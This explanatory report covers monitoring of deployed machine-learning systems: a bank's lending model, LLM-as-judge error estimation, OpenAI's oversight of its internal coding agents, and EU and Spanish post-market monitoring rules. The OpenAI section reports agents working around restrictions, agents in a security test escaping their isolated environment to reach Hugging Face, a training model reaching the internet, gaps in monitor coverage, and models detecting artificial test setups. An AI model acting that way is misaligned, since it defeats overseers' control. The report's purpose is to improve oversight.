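Each approval by the lending model is in effect a forecast that the borrower will not default within a year. In the baseline, 95% of these forecasts were correct. The bank must wait a year to learn how accurate today's approvals were, and by then the model may have approved over a million more applicants. Card fraud comes to light sooner, within days or weeks, when customers report payments they did not make. But Solozobov points out that banks must also test and approve any replacement model, so the time from first suspicion to confirmation can be six months or more.

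Three months after approval, the only loans with a settled outcome are those that have already defaulted, so accuracy among settled loans is a misleading zero. The bank should instead compare loans at the same age. For example, it can compare the share of March loans that defaulted within three months with the same share for earlier loans.

Waiting doesn't show whether applicants the bank refused would have repaid. Some teams in the focus groups dealt with this problem by not acting on the model's prediction in a small share of cases. At the bank, this would mean lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse, and accepting some extra defaults. Other teams said that regulation or business risk ruled out such an experiment.

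### Substitutes for late answers

The most direct substitute is a labelled sample, for which people work out the correct answer to randomly chosen cases. The number they need depends on how small a change the bank wants to notice. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for detecting a rise in an error rate from p₀ to p₁:

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Suppose the bank wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%, which is a rise in errors from 5% to 7%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy has not changed, which sets z₁ at 1.645. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which sets z₂ at 0.842. Squaring (0.359 + 0.215) ÷ 0.02 = 28.7 gives a sample of about 820 labelled cases. An optional correction for small samples adds 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 cases. Detecting a fall to 94% takes about 3,100 cases, because halving the difference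 roughly quadruples the sample.

Labeling 820 cases at 15 minutes each takes 205 hours of staff time. The method assumes that the sample is random and that a careful person can find the right answer now. The second assumption holds when the task is deciding whether a document is genuine. For a loan, a specialist can check whether the decision follows the bank's policy, but can't know whether the borrower will repay. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs, their errors are as large as the fall the bank is looking for.

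A cheaper approach uses an early event that tends to precede the outcome. Suppose 4% of past borrowers missed a payment in the first three months, and 5% defaulted within the year. If 5.6% of this spring's borrowers miss an early payment, the bank can forecast that about 7% will default. The forecast is reliable only if the ratio between the two rates stays the same. If the bank starts to offer a payment-free first quarter, nobody can miss an early payment and the forecast falls to zero, even though the borrowers are no safer. Solozobov also lists disagreement between two models as an early signal, though two models trained on the same past loans can make the same errors.

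Engineers can also estimate performance from old cases with known outcomes by giving more weight to those that resemble current ones. Suppose half of the bank's borrowers have lower incomes and 9% of them default, while 1% of the other half default, for an average of 5%. If the lower-income share grows to 52%, the reweighted estimate is 0.52 × 9% + 0.48 × 1%, or about 5.2%. This assumes the default rate within each group has stayed the same.

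The same change in incomes could have a much worse cause, such as a downturn that raises the share of borrowers who will default, since 90% of defaulters have lower incomes. If defaulters and reliable borrowers each keep their previous income mix, a lower-income share of 52% means that 9.75% of all borrowers will default. The PSI for incomes is 0.002 in both cases, and engineers cannot tell from the applications which has happened. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that the same unlabelled data can fit different error rates, so any estimate of the error rate made without labels rests on an assumption about what has changed.

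Reweighting also fails when the change comes from a data fault. In one test, Leest and colleagues estimated the cancellation model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. After a real change in customers' behaviour, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had not changed. After a failed lookup set half of the activity records to zero, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.16 and the assumption of no change by 0.09. Reweighting had treated customers with missing records as inactive.

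Their remedy is to reproduce the fault on old cases. The bank could take past loans with known outcomes and delete the income from the same share of them as in the web form fault. It would then fill the gaps as the live software does, reweight the loans to match current applicants and score them again. The drop in accuracy is an estimate of the damage, which engineers can use to judge how urgent the repair is. In tests with real loans from the US company LendingClub and artificial missing values, the accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 for reweighting alone and 6.7 for assuming no change. For the F1 score, however, assuming no change was the best of the three. The method works only if engineers have already identified the fault, and in the twelve-week test it missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled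 for unknown reasons.

The last substitute is the model's own confidence. If the approved loans have an average predicted default risk of 5.2%, the bank can expect 52 defaults per 1,000 loans and an accuracy of 94.8%. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the loans with a predicted risk of 5% default. A change in the relation between inputs and answers destroys calibration. In the downturn, the model would still predict 5.2% while 9.75% defaulted. Solozobov warns that such estimates are usually too optimistic just when accurate ones matter most.

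*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a tool that estimates a model's performance from its confidence. The tool relies on an old calibration still holding on new data, which the paper calls "an assumption, not a guarantee". The paper recommends calculating confidence in several ways, because a large disagreement between the results suggests that the data have changed too much for the method to work. Once outcomes arrive, engineers can check the calibration itself. In an experiment with an image classifier, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) kept a running score that rises as evidence of miscalibration builds up. The classifier's raw confidence was badly calibrated from the start, so engineers have to correct it before they can monitor it. The corrected confidence also became miscalibrated when kinds of image absent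 from the calibration data appeared. Charts that looked for errors in the wrong direction missed this, so engineers would need to watch for probabilities that are too high as well as too low.

### Measuring by subgroup

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of the bank's borrowers are under 25, and the model's accuracy for them falls from 95% to 80% while it stays at 95% for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls only to 94.25%. The bank would need about 5,500 labelled loans to detect the overall fall, but only about 35 labelled loans to people under 25 to detect the fall in their group. A random sample of 700 borrowers would include about 35 people under 25.

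Four of the seven focus groups tracked metrics by customer segment, such as country or type of customer, which also helped to locate faults. When one team's model output shifted, every segment was affected, some with more false alarms and others with more missed cases. This suggested a fault inside the system, since an event such as a national holiday would affect only one country. The cause turned out to be an outage in another service.

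Accuracy figures for loans cover only people whom the bank approved. If the model wrongly refuses many applicants under 25, the accuracy figure for that group may still look excellent. The bank therefore also compares approval rates, missing values and successful appeals by group. Where the law allows, it can monitor for unequal treatment using a sensitive attribute, such as ethnic origin, that it keeps out of the model. Each added group means more checks and smaller samples, which lead to more false alarms.

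### Using context to interpret an alarm

The bank's engineers can see from the PSI of 0.135 that applicants' incomes have fallen, but they still have to decide what to do. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, that this decision depends on information outside the model's inputs and outputs. Three explanations would fit the bank's PSI.

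| Possible cause | Where engineers look | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An advertising campaign aimed at students | The marketing calendar, and applications by age | Wait, and check that the model handles students well |
| A rival bank has attracted higher earners for good | Market news, and customers who have left | Test the model on the new mix and retrain it if necessary |
| The form now asks for income after tax | The log of software changes, and online against branch applications | Repair the form and score the affected applications again |

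The review recommends that teams prepare this information before an alarm, as two maps. One describes the world that the model is about, including customer groups, causes of default, holidays and expected events. The other describes the software, including the source of each input, the steps that transform it and changes that other teams have announced. The review organises existing work and does not test whether such maps improve monitoring.

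The focus groups suggest that few teams have the diagrams and records that help engineers trace faults. Two of the seven teams had diagrams showing how data flowed through their systems, and one used its diagram to quickly find the filter that was removing data. Another team, without a diagram, spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a fault to a changed setting. That team recorded every settings change, but nobody linked the record to the alerts. No team kept a systematic record of outside events, so engineers asked business analysts about them.

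Guessing the cause wrongly can make things worse. One team reported that its model, retrained on data from a temporary event, adapted to the event and then performed badly when it ended. The team reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as missing values in an input and a shift in the model's output. At the bank, this rule would miss a fault that replaced good decisions with bad ones but left the approval rate unchanged.

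Engineers can also use context to detect changes that drift measures cannot. When interest rates rise, the bank's inputs may look the same for months, but engineers who read about the rise in the news can check early missed payments among borrowers with variable rates without waiting for an alert.

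## What engineers measure in language models and agents

The bank can mark the lending model's forecast right or wrong once the borrower repays or defaults, but a reply from the customer assistant seldom has such a clear outcome. A reply about repaying a loan early may contain five statements, four of them right and one out of date, or it may be accurate throughout but leave out a fee the customer needed to know about. Software cannot simply compare the text with a stored answer, because many differently worded replies would be acceptable.

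Even when people agree on which statements are wrong, the error rate depends on whether they count statements or replies. If 1,000 replies contain 5,000 statements and 50 of those are wrong, the error rate per statement is 1%. The share of replies containing an error is 5% if every wrong statement is in a different reply, but 1% if they come five to a reply.

An agent works through a task in steps. If any mistake spoiled the result, a run of 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, would succeed 82% of the time. But an agent may detect a failed step and repeat it, or reach the right result through a step it should never have taken. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate of whole tasks from that of steps, and have to measure both.

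### Indicators for answers and tasks

The table lists the main indicators. For the last five, suppose the bank's assistant can use software tools to replace a lost card.

| Indicator | Calculation | What decides each case |
|---|---|---|
| Support by sources | Factual statements that the supplied documents back up ÷ all factual statements | A reader |
| Policy-violation rate | Replies that break a written rule ÷ all conversations, or ÷ requests that the rule covers | A reader |
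| Wrongful refusals | Refused requests that the assistant should have met ÷ all requests it should have met | A reader |
| Task completion | Tasks that reach the required end state ÷ tasks started | Software, where it can check the end state |
| Failed tool calls | Calls that return an error ÷ all calls | Software |
| Unneeded tool calls | Calls that contribute nothing to the task ÷ all calls | Software for exact repeats, a reader for the rest |
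| Steps per task | Median and 95th percentile | Software |
| Cost per completed task | Cost of all runs, including failures ÷ completed tasks | Software |

Assistants like the bank's usually search the company's documents and write a reply from the passages they find, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Naveed and colleagues stress that engineers have to measure the search and the writing separately to tell where a poor answer came from. If the passage on early repayment never reached the model, the search needs repair. If the model had the passage and contradicted it, the fault is in the model or its instructions. A reply that its passage supports can still be wrong, for example if it repeats a fee table that the bank replaced last month, and a model can state the right fee from its training with no passage behind it.

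The bank needs to track both policy violations and wrongful refusals. If 30 of its 10,000 daily customers ask for something the assistant must not do, such as recommending shares, and it complies three times, the violation rate is 0.03% of all conversations but 10% of the forbidden requests. If it also wrongly refuses 100 of the other 9,970 customers, the wrongful refusal rate is 1%. An update that makes the assistant more cautious might cut violations from three to one but raise wrongful refusals to 400, which engineers tracking only violations would record as an improvement.

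Task completion rates depend heavily on which tasks people assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for the coding agents its own researchers use. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The same agents would have an overall success rate of about 44% if four-fifths of an organisation's tasks were of the shorter kind and the rest of the longer kind, but about 37% if the proportions were reversed. The type of work matters even more, since success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing a certain kind of server code. Engineers should therefore compare completion rates only within groups of similar tasks.

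Engineers also have to decide what counts as completing a task. An agent's message that it has finished is weak evidence. If a customer loses a card, software can check that the old card is blocked and that the bank has ordered a new one. But Naveed and colleagues point out that a correct final answer may conceal loops, unneeded tool calls or an unsafe action along the way. An assistant that blocked both of a customer's cards, then unblocked the one that wasn't lost, would pass the check, although the customer might have been unable to pay by card in the meantime.

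Cost per completed task includes the money spent on failures. A model that costs €0.40 per run and completes 80% of its tasks costs €0.50 per completed task, while one that costs €0.30 per run and completes 50% costs €0.60. Averages can also mislead, because a few heavy users or looping agents can account for most of the spending. At OpenAI the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The median had risen 62% in a month, so a fixed spending threshold would soon have raised alerts about ordinary work.

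### A model as judge

Measuring several of these indicators requires reading the conversations. At two minutes each, people would need more than 330 hours a day to read the assistant's 10,000 daily conversations. Engineers therefore often use a second large language model (LLM) to read them, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The bank's monitor for serious errors works this way. Setting up such a judge takes four steps.

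The bank can afford to run a judge on every conversation, but people can label only some of them, so it starts by choosing a sample. A random sample gives an estimate of how often a fault occurs, while a sample aimed at suspicious conversations turns up more faults for the same effort. LASER, a method from OpenAI, uses simple classifiers together with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. The share of faults in a targeted sample is far above the true rate, so the bank has to keep the two kinds of sample separate.

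Next the engineers write a rubric, the judge's grading instructions. A question like "Is this a good answer?" can lead the judge to reward length and politeness. A better question is whether the reply states any fee, rate or deadline that the supplied passages do not support. The rubric should cover one fault at a time and explain how to grade borderline cases. The judge also needs the documents the assistant had, because without them it can check the reply only against what it learned in training.

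The judge then returns a verdict, ideally a yes or no and the sentence that prompted it, so that a person can check it quickly. The software stores the verdict with the versions of the judge and the rubric. If the judge's provider replaces the underlying model, the share of flagged conversations can jump even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Finally, people label some of the same conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the engineers compare the labels with the verdicts to calculate the judge's recall and false alarm rate. Measuring recall takes plenty of true errors, and the bank would need about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 of them, so it will have to use errors found through complaints and audits. The judge probably catches these more often than other errors, because somebody has already noticed them.

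Human labels also contain errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that people agree on the right answer or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. If two trained readers at the bank disagree about 3% of conversations, they cannot tell whether the judge's false alarm rate is 1% or 2% until they agree on what counts as an error.

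### How often judges are wrong

Youden's index, the recall minus the false alarm rate, summarizes a judge's quality in one number. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The bank's monitor scores 0.89. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the index for two judge models that graded two smaller models' answers to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

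| Subject | Judge | Index on answers from Gemma 3 12B | Index on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The lowest value has a margin of error that includes zero, so Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma's biology answers may have been useless. The same judge could also be much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, so a bank that tested its judge on last year's assistant cannot assume the figures hold for this year's.

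An imperfect judge makes the measured difference between two assistants smaller than the true difference. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. An assistant that is right half the time would score 60% with this judge, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%. The true gap of 45 points is multiplied by the judge's index, 0.6, and shows up as 27. The raw score is too high for assistants whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it. In their simulations, margins of error calculated from raw scores almost never included the true accuracy.

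### Correcting a measured rate

If the bank knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the share of conversations flagged to the share with a serious error. The judge flags true errors at the rate of its recall, and harmless conversations at its false alarm rate:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the formula that the bank applied to its loan officers' overrides. Epidemiologists have long used it for imperfect screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges:

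true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

The bank's judge flags 1.089% of conversations, so the true rate is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. Nearly all of these flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends on the small remainder. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the bank is slightly wrong about the judge's accuracy.

| Assumed false alarm rate | Assumed recall | Estimated true rate | Serious errors a day |
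|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 90% | 0.32% | 32 |
| 0.9% | 90% | 0.21% | 21 |
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 1.05% | 90% | 0.04% | 4 |
| 1.1% | 90% | −0.01% | Impossible |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.11% | 11 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of ten points in the recall barely changes it. The bank would struggle to measure the false alarm rate that precisely. If the judge flagged ten of 1,000 conversations that people had labelled harmless, the false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected estimate anywhere from zero to about 0.6%. Estimating the true rate to within 0.1 points would take about 48,000 labelled harmless conversations. People could reach the same precision without the judge by reading about 3,800 randomly chosen conversations.

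Lee and colleagues derived a general condition for when a corrected judge does better than using the same human labels to answer the question directly. With the bank's error rates and large samples, the judge does better only if more than about 1.4% of conversations contain an error. If a judge's two kinds of mistake are equally common and its index is below 0.71, it cannot do better, however common errors are in the conversations. All eight values in Fiedler's table are below 0.71, although the requirement is looser when one kind of mistake is much rarer than the other. Lee and colleagues also tested seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None met the condition, though the strongest came close. On an easier benchmark, even a small model met it.

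The bank can estimate the rate of rare errors more accurately by having people read the flagged conversations. In ten days the judge flags about 1,090, of which people confirm about 90 as serious errors. That is 0.09% of the 100,000 conversations, and dividing by the judge's 90% recall gives an estimated error rate of 0.1%. This calculation doesn't use the false alarm rate. Chance could move the 90 by about 19 either way, so the range is roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. The reading takes about 55 hours at three minutes per conversation. The main weakness is now the recall figure. If the judge really catches only 45% of serious errors, the true rate is twice the estimate, and the bank couldn't tell from the flagged conversations.

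Judges are more useful for common faults, such as unsupported statements. Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ held up better than the formula above when the judge was poor. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flagged share in all conversations − judge's flagged share in the sample)

The weight λ reflects how much the judge's verdicts help to predict the human ones. If people find errors in 5% of a random sample, while the judge flags 6% of that sample and 7% of all conversations, a weight of 0.8 gives an estimate of 5% + 0.8 × (7% − 6%) = 5.8%. If the judge's verdicts don't help, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues argue that such methods go wrong when the labelled cases come from a different mix than the current ones. Their own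 formula still works after such a change if the judge's error rates stay the same, but Fiedler's biology results undermine that assumption. The bank can avoid most of this problem with PPI++ by labelling a fresh random sample of current conversations every month, which takes time.

### When nothing turns up

Reviewers sometimes read a large sample and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3 ÷ n. Finding no errors in 3,000 cases therefore leaves a rate of up to about 0.1% possible. For the assistant, that could mean ten serious errors a day, so the result is consistent with the bank's actual situation. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the bank would need 300,000 cases without an error.

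The limit holds only if the readers would have recognised every error and the sample resembles normal use. If the readers, or a judge working in their place, catch only half the errors, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Three thousand conversations from one quiet weekend are poor evidence of the error rate on a day when interest rates change.

### Comparing behaviour after a model update

A new model version can change every indicator in the table at once, and a simple comparison of the weeks before and after its release cannot show whether the model or its users caused the changes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that users, tasks and settings change between versions, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that monitors miss some of them. Safeguards that block an action also prevent engineers from seeing what the model would have done next.

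One remedy is to have each version continue the same fixed set of past conversations, which extends the method Williams and colleagues used to forecast faults before release. For agents, OpenAI uses another language model to imitate the tools' responses, so that an agent can take a different route from the recorded one. The imitation is based on a snapshot of the files and a record of the tool calls from the original session. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the imitation can let a model detect that the situation is artificial, which can change how it behaves.

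At the bank, engineers could run 500 old conversations through both versions. If 40 replies improve and 15 get worse, the average rises by five points, but engineers should read the 15 most closely because they may share a new fault. The judge's errors can also distort the comparison. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the two models were 0.3 points apart, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put them 4.6 points apart with the other model ahead. Correcting the verdicts can make this worse. When Fiedler applied one set of judge error rates to both models in the harder subject, one estimate confidently put the wrong model ahead. Engineers should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately on each version's answers before they trust a small difference.

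### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking as a judge to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding agent traffic. The judge received the entire record of each session, including the agent's reasoning and every tool call, and more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents working around restrictions to finish tasks, but no sabotage or scheming (the covert pursuit of other goals). The rule for empty samples applies only loosely here, since nobody knows how often the judge would catch an agent that was hiding its intentions.

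A coverage percentage depends heavily on which agents and models it counts, as later figures show. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's monitoring over the summer with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful qualified for monitoring. This estimate includes agents that do work other than coding and excludes weaker models, so it need not contradict the 99.9% figure. The gap mattered in July 2026, when agents in an internal security test broke out of their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those tests, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language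 report *OpenAI*.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a later expansion of the system, which now covers all internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Most other traffic first passes through cheap classifiers that examine the model's internal activity and send what they flag to more expensive reviewers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5% of the traffic the classifiers don't flag also goes to the next reviewer. This sample is the only part of the design that can show what the classifiers miss, and it finds misses slowly when they are rare. If the bank sent a random 5% of its unflagged conversations to a reader, it would find one missed error about every 20 days.

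The system sorts its findings by the response they need. One automated investigator looks for security incidents that may require somebody to step in, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. Some critical alerts pause the agent's work automatically. In September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

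OpenAI's high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, half the time the company gave in March, but the two figures cover different traffic. Diario TI reports that alerts can wake staff at any hour only for the training of the most advanced models. For most other traffic, alerts go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms. Engineers therefore cannot use the delay for one kind of work to estimate the delay for another. OpenAI has published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many problems the alerts represent. It did report that judges built on a stronger model caught significantly more cases than judges built on weaker ones, though it had tuned the judge's instructions for the stronger model.

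### Learning from usage in aggregate

Judges look for the faults described in a rubric. To find others, engineers need to know what people use a system for and where it fails, preferably without reading private conversations. At the bank, software could first remove names and account numbers. A model told to leave out personal details would then summarize each conversation in one line, such as "asks to move a repayment date; assistant explains the online form". Software would group similar lines, and a model would name each group. The software would discard groups with fewer than 50 customers, and analysts would see only the remaining groups' names, sizes and figures such as refusal rates.

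Suppose the group of conversations about repayment dates grows from 80 a day to 300, and 40% of these customers ask the same question again. The engineers now know, without opening a conversation, that something is wrong with the form or the explanation. Other user reactions can also reveal faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find and diagnose unknown faults from users' responses. The method depends on users noticing the fault, and a customer who is confidently given a wrong interest rate may simply thank the assistant.

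The minimum group size that protects customers also hides rare problems. The assistant's ten serious errors a day, scattered over many topics, would never form a group of 50. Even a group that meets the minimum can reveal too much if the model that writes the descriptions includes an unusual illness or the name of a small employer, so somebody has to check a sample of the descriptions before analysts see them.

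Once a group points to a fault, engineers usually need to read actual conversations to find its cause, but privacy rules may hinder this, as they did for Anthropic in 2025. The bank could ask customers who report a bad answer for permission to read that conversation. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring for outside customers does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This protects customers' data, but it leaves OpenAI without the routine human labels it would need to measure how often its judge is wrong in those conversations.

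## What regulators need to know about systems in use

Regulators depend on information from providers and operators, which often arrives months after the event. They may also have to compare figures from companies that measure different things in different ways. Seeing the bank's live dashboard would not help much with these problems. The table lists four things that would help, using the lending model as the example.

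| What the regulator needs | At the bank | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring plan | Each indicator with its baseline, its threshold and the person responsible | Did anyone decide in advance what would count as a problem? |
| Records to inspect | Scores, model versions, alerts, and what staff did about them | Did staff follow the plan? |
| Comparable performance figures | Share of approved borrowers who default within a year, by model version and age group | Is the system getting worse, or doing worse than others? |
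| Incidents, with a measure of use | Harmful errors per million applications | How often does the system cause harm? |

An official can use the records to recalculate the figures. If the bank reports 95% accuracy, it may have forecast correctly for 9,500 of 10,000 loans that are all a year old, or for 19 of 20 loans that a manager picked.

### Article 72 of the AI Act

In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must base their post-market monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, monitoring must continue throughout the system's lifetime and should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers must collect data that lets them judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, human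 oversight and accuracy. Where relevant, they also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The monitoring duty falls on the provider, but the deployer often holds the data needed to meet it. If a bank bought its lending model, only the bank learns which borrowers repay. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so a supplier that wants regular repayment figures would be wise to require them in the contract. If the bank developed the model and uses it under its own name, the bank is the provider and already has the data.

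Before the amendment, the Commission had to set out a template and a list of required elements for the plan in a binding act by 2 February 2026. It now has to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, describes the new template as voluntary in its recitals and argues that this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. Some flexibility makes sense, since a lending model and an insulin pump need different indicators. But if two suppliers of lending models choose different indicators, baselines and reporting periods, an authority can't tell from their figures which model is doing worse. Article 72 also doesn't require an incident rate or a count of uses. The Commission could include both in its template, but providers could still leave them out.

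The start date of the duty is less clear. Legislators postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone Article 72, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 should apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring duty as in force since that day for AI in regulated products. But providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, and it is hard to see what an authority could hold against them in the meantime.

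The bank's existing lending model may stay outside the Act even after the postponed rules start. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A regulator's right to see a plan for the model could therefore depend on whether retraining it on newer loans counts as a significant design change.

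Financial institutions that are providers of credit-scoring systems can also build the elements of Article 72 into the monitoring they already run under EU financial services law, provided that it protects people equally well. The article describes them as using the Commission's template to do this, which is hard to reconcile with the legislators' description of the template as voluntary.

### The Spanish guide

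Until the Commission's template appears, providers can consult a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). The guide came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities work through the Act's requirements together. The December 2025 version predates the amendment and still reproduces the old Article 72.

AESIA treats data as an indicator only when it has a scale and a known consequence. Suppose an insulin pump records a blood sugar level of 115 mg/dL. The scale is the acceptable range, 70 to 99 mg/dL. The consequence is that somebody must examine the patient's condition in depth, because the level is unusually high.

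An annex lists 27 indicators in four tables, with a sample reading and a sample range for each indicator. AESIA intends them as a minimum to build on, except for the security indicators, which are only examples.

| Table | Example of an indicator | Sample reading | Sample range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (8 indicators) | Average time per prediction | 0.65 seconds | 0.2 to 2.5 seconds |
| | Accuracy | 97% | 85% to 100% |
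| Infrastructure (8) | Memory in use | 70% | 30% to 95% |
| User actions (6) | Logins per day | 500 | 100 to 1,000 |
| | Places one user logs in from | 3 | 1 to 20 |
| Security (5) | Failed logins per day | 50 | 0 to 100 |
| | Unauthorised changes to files | 1 | None, since a single change matters |

In the plan, the provider records each indicator's data source, normal range and related risk. It also lists every alert and states how often each recurring check takes place and who is responsible for it. An inspector can verify that the provider keeps these commitments, for example by asking for the last six results of a monthly accuracy check.

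AESIA illustrates continuous monitoring with an invented case about the insulin pump. Its software normally makes about 45 predictions a minute, but the number suddenly rises to 3,640. The monitoring software collects the count from the pump's log, compares it with the normal range and notifies the supervisors by email or text message. They check the records, find that only one device is affected and conclude that someone must inspect it on site. They then write a report that an official who had never seen the pump could follow. In it they explain what the pump is for, when the anomaly began, how many devices it affected, what effect it had and what they have done so far. They can attach the pump's settings, an extract from its log and their own notes.

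### What fixed ranges miss

The pump's count rose 81-fold, so almost any sensible upper limit would have caught it. The lower limit is harder to get right. In the annex, AESIA gives the same pump an expected range of 90 to 180 predictions a minute. With that range, the usual 45 would have set off alerts long before the fault, and supervisors might have stopped reading them. The general example for this indicator runs from 200 to 22,000, so 3,640 would have counted as normal. AESIA warns that its examples are not specifications, but regulators still have reason to ask which baseline a range came from, because a provider could easily copy one from a guide or template.

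Two other sample ranges contradict each other. They allow accuracy between 85% and 100%, and an error rate between 0% and 10%. Since the error rate is 100% minus accuracy, a model with 87% accuracy has a 13% error rate, which is within the first range but outside the second.

A bigger limitation is that only four of the 27 indicators measure whether the system's answers are right: error rate, accuracy, recall and F1 score. AESIA notes that providers often cannot measure these in real time because the correct answers arrive later, as repayments do for the bank. It therefore moves these measurements to periodic checks, so the live alerts depend on speed, volume, hardware, logins and changes in the inputs. A pump could make 45 wrong predictions a minute without triggering any of them.

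For the periodic checks, AESIA recommends a control sample. In its example, a system recommends employees for promotion, human resources staff assess some employees in the old way, and the provider compares their decisions with the system's. The bank's loan officers could do the same with some applications, although an authority would still want the repayment figures when they arrive.

Periodic checks against a fixed minimum can miss a steady decline. AESIA imagines three tests in a system's first month, with accuracy of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2%, against a minimum of 98%. All three pass, yet the error rate has doubled twice, from 0.2% to 0.8%. If it doubled again, the fourth test would also pass, at 98.4%, with eight times the error rate of the first. AESIA recommends keeping the history of results and looking for a trend. The history should include the size of each test, because chance could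 easily produce a rise from two errors to four in tests of 1,000 cases, but would rarely produce the equivalent rise from 20 to 40 in tests of 10,000.

AESIA also advises caution when results improve without any change to the system, because people may have started feeding it the cases it handles well. If a company retrains the promotion system on promotions the system recommended, the retraining can steadily reinforce the system's original bias.

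### One word, two figures

Regulators can compare figures from two providers only if both calculate them in the same way. AESIA defines accuracy in its annex as the share of all predictions that are correct. But when it advises providers on explaining results to managers, it uses "96% accuracy" to mean that 96 of every 100 people recommended for promotion deserved it, which is precision.

The same system can have very different precision, accuracy and recall. Suppose it assesses 1,000 employees and recommends 100 for promotion, of whom 96 deserve it. Among the 900 it does not recommend, 60 also deserve promotion. Its precision is 96%, its accuracy 93.6% and its recall only 62%. AESIA tells providers to add that the 96% leaves out mistakes about people who were not promoted. A regulator would be safer asking for the four counts behind the percentages (96, 4, 60 and 840), because officials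 can calculate any of these measures from them.

### What US bank supervisors expect

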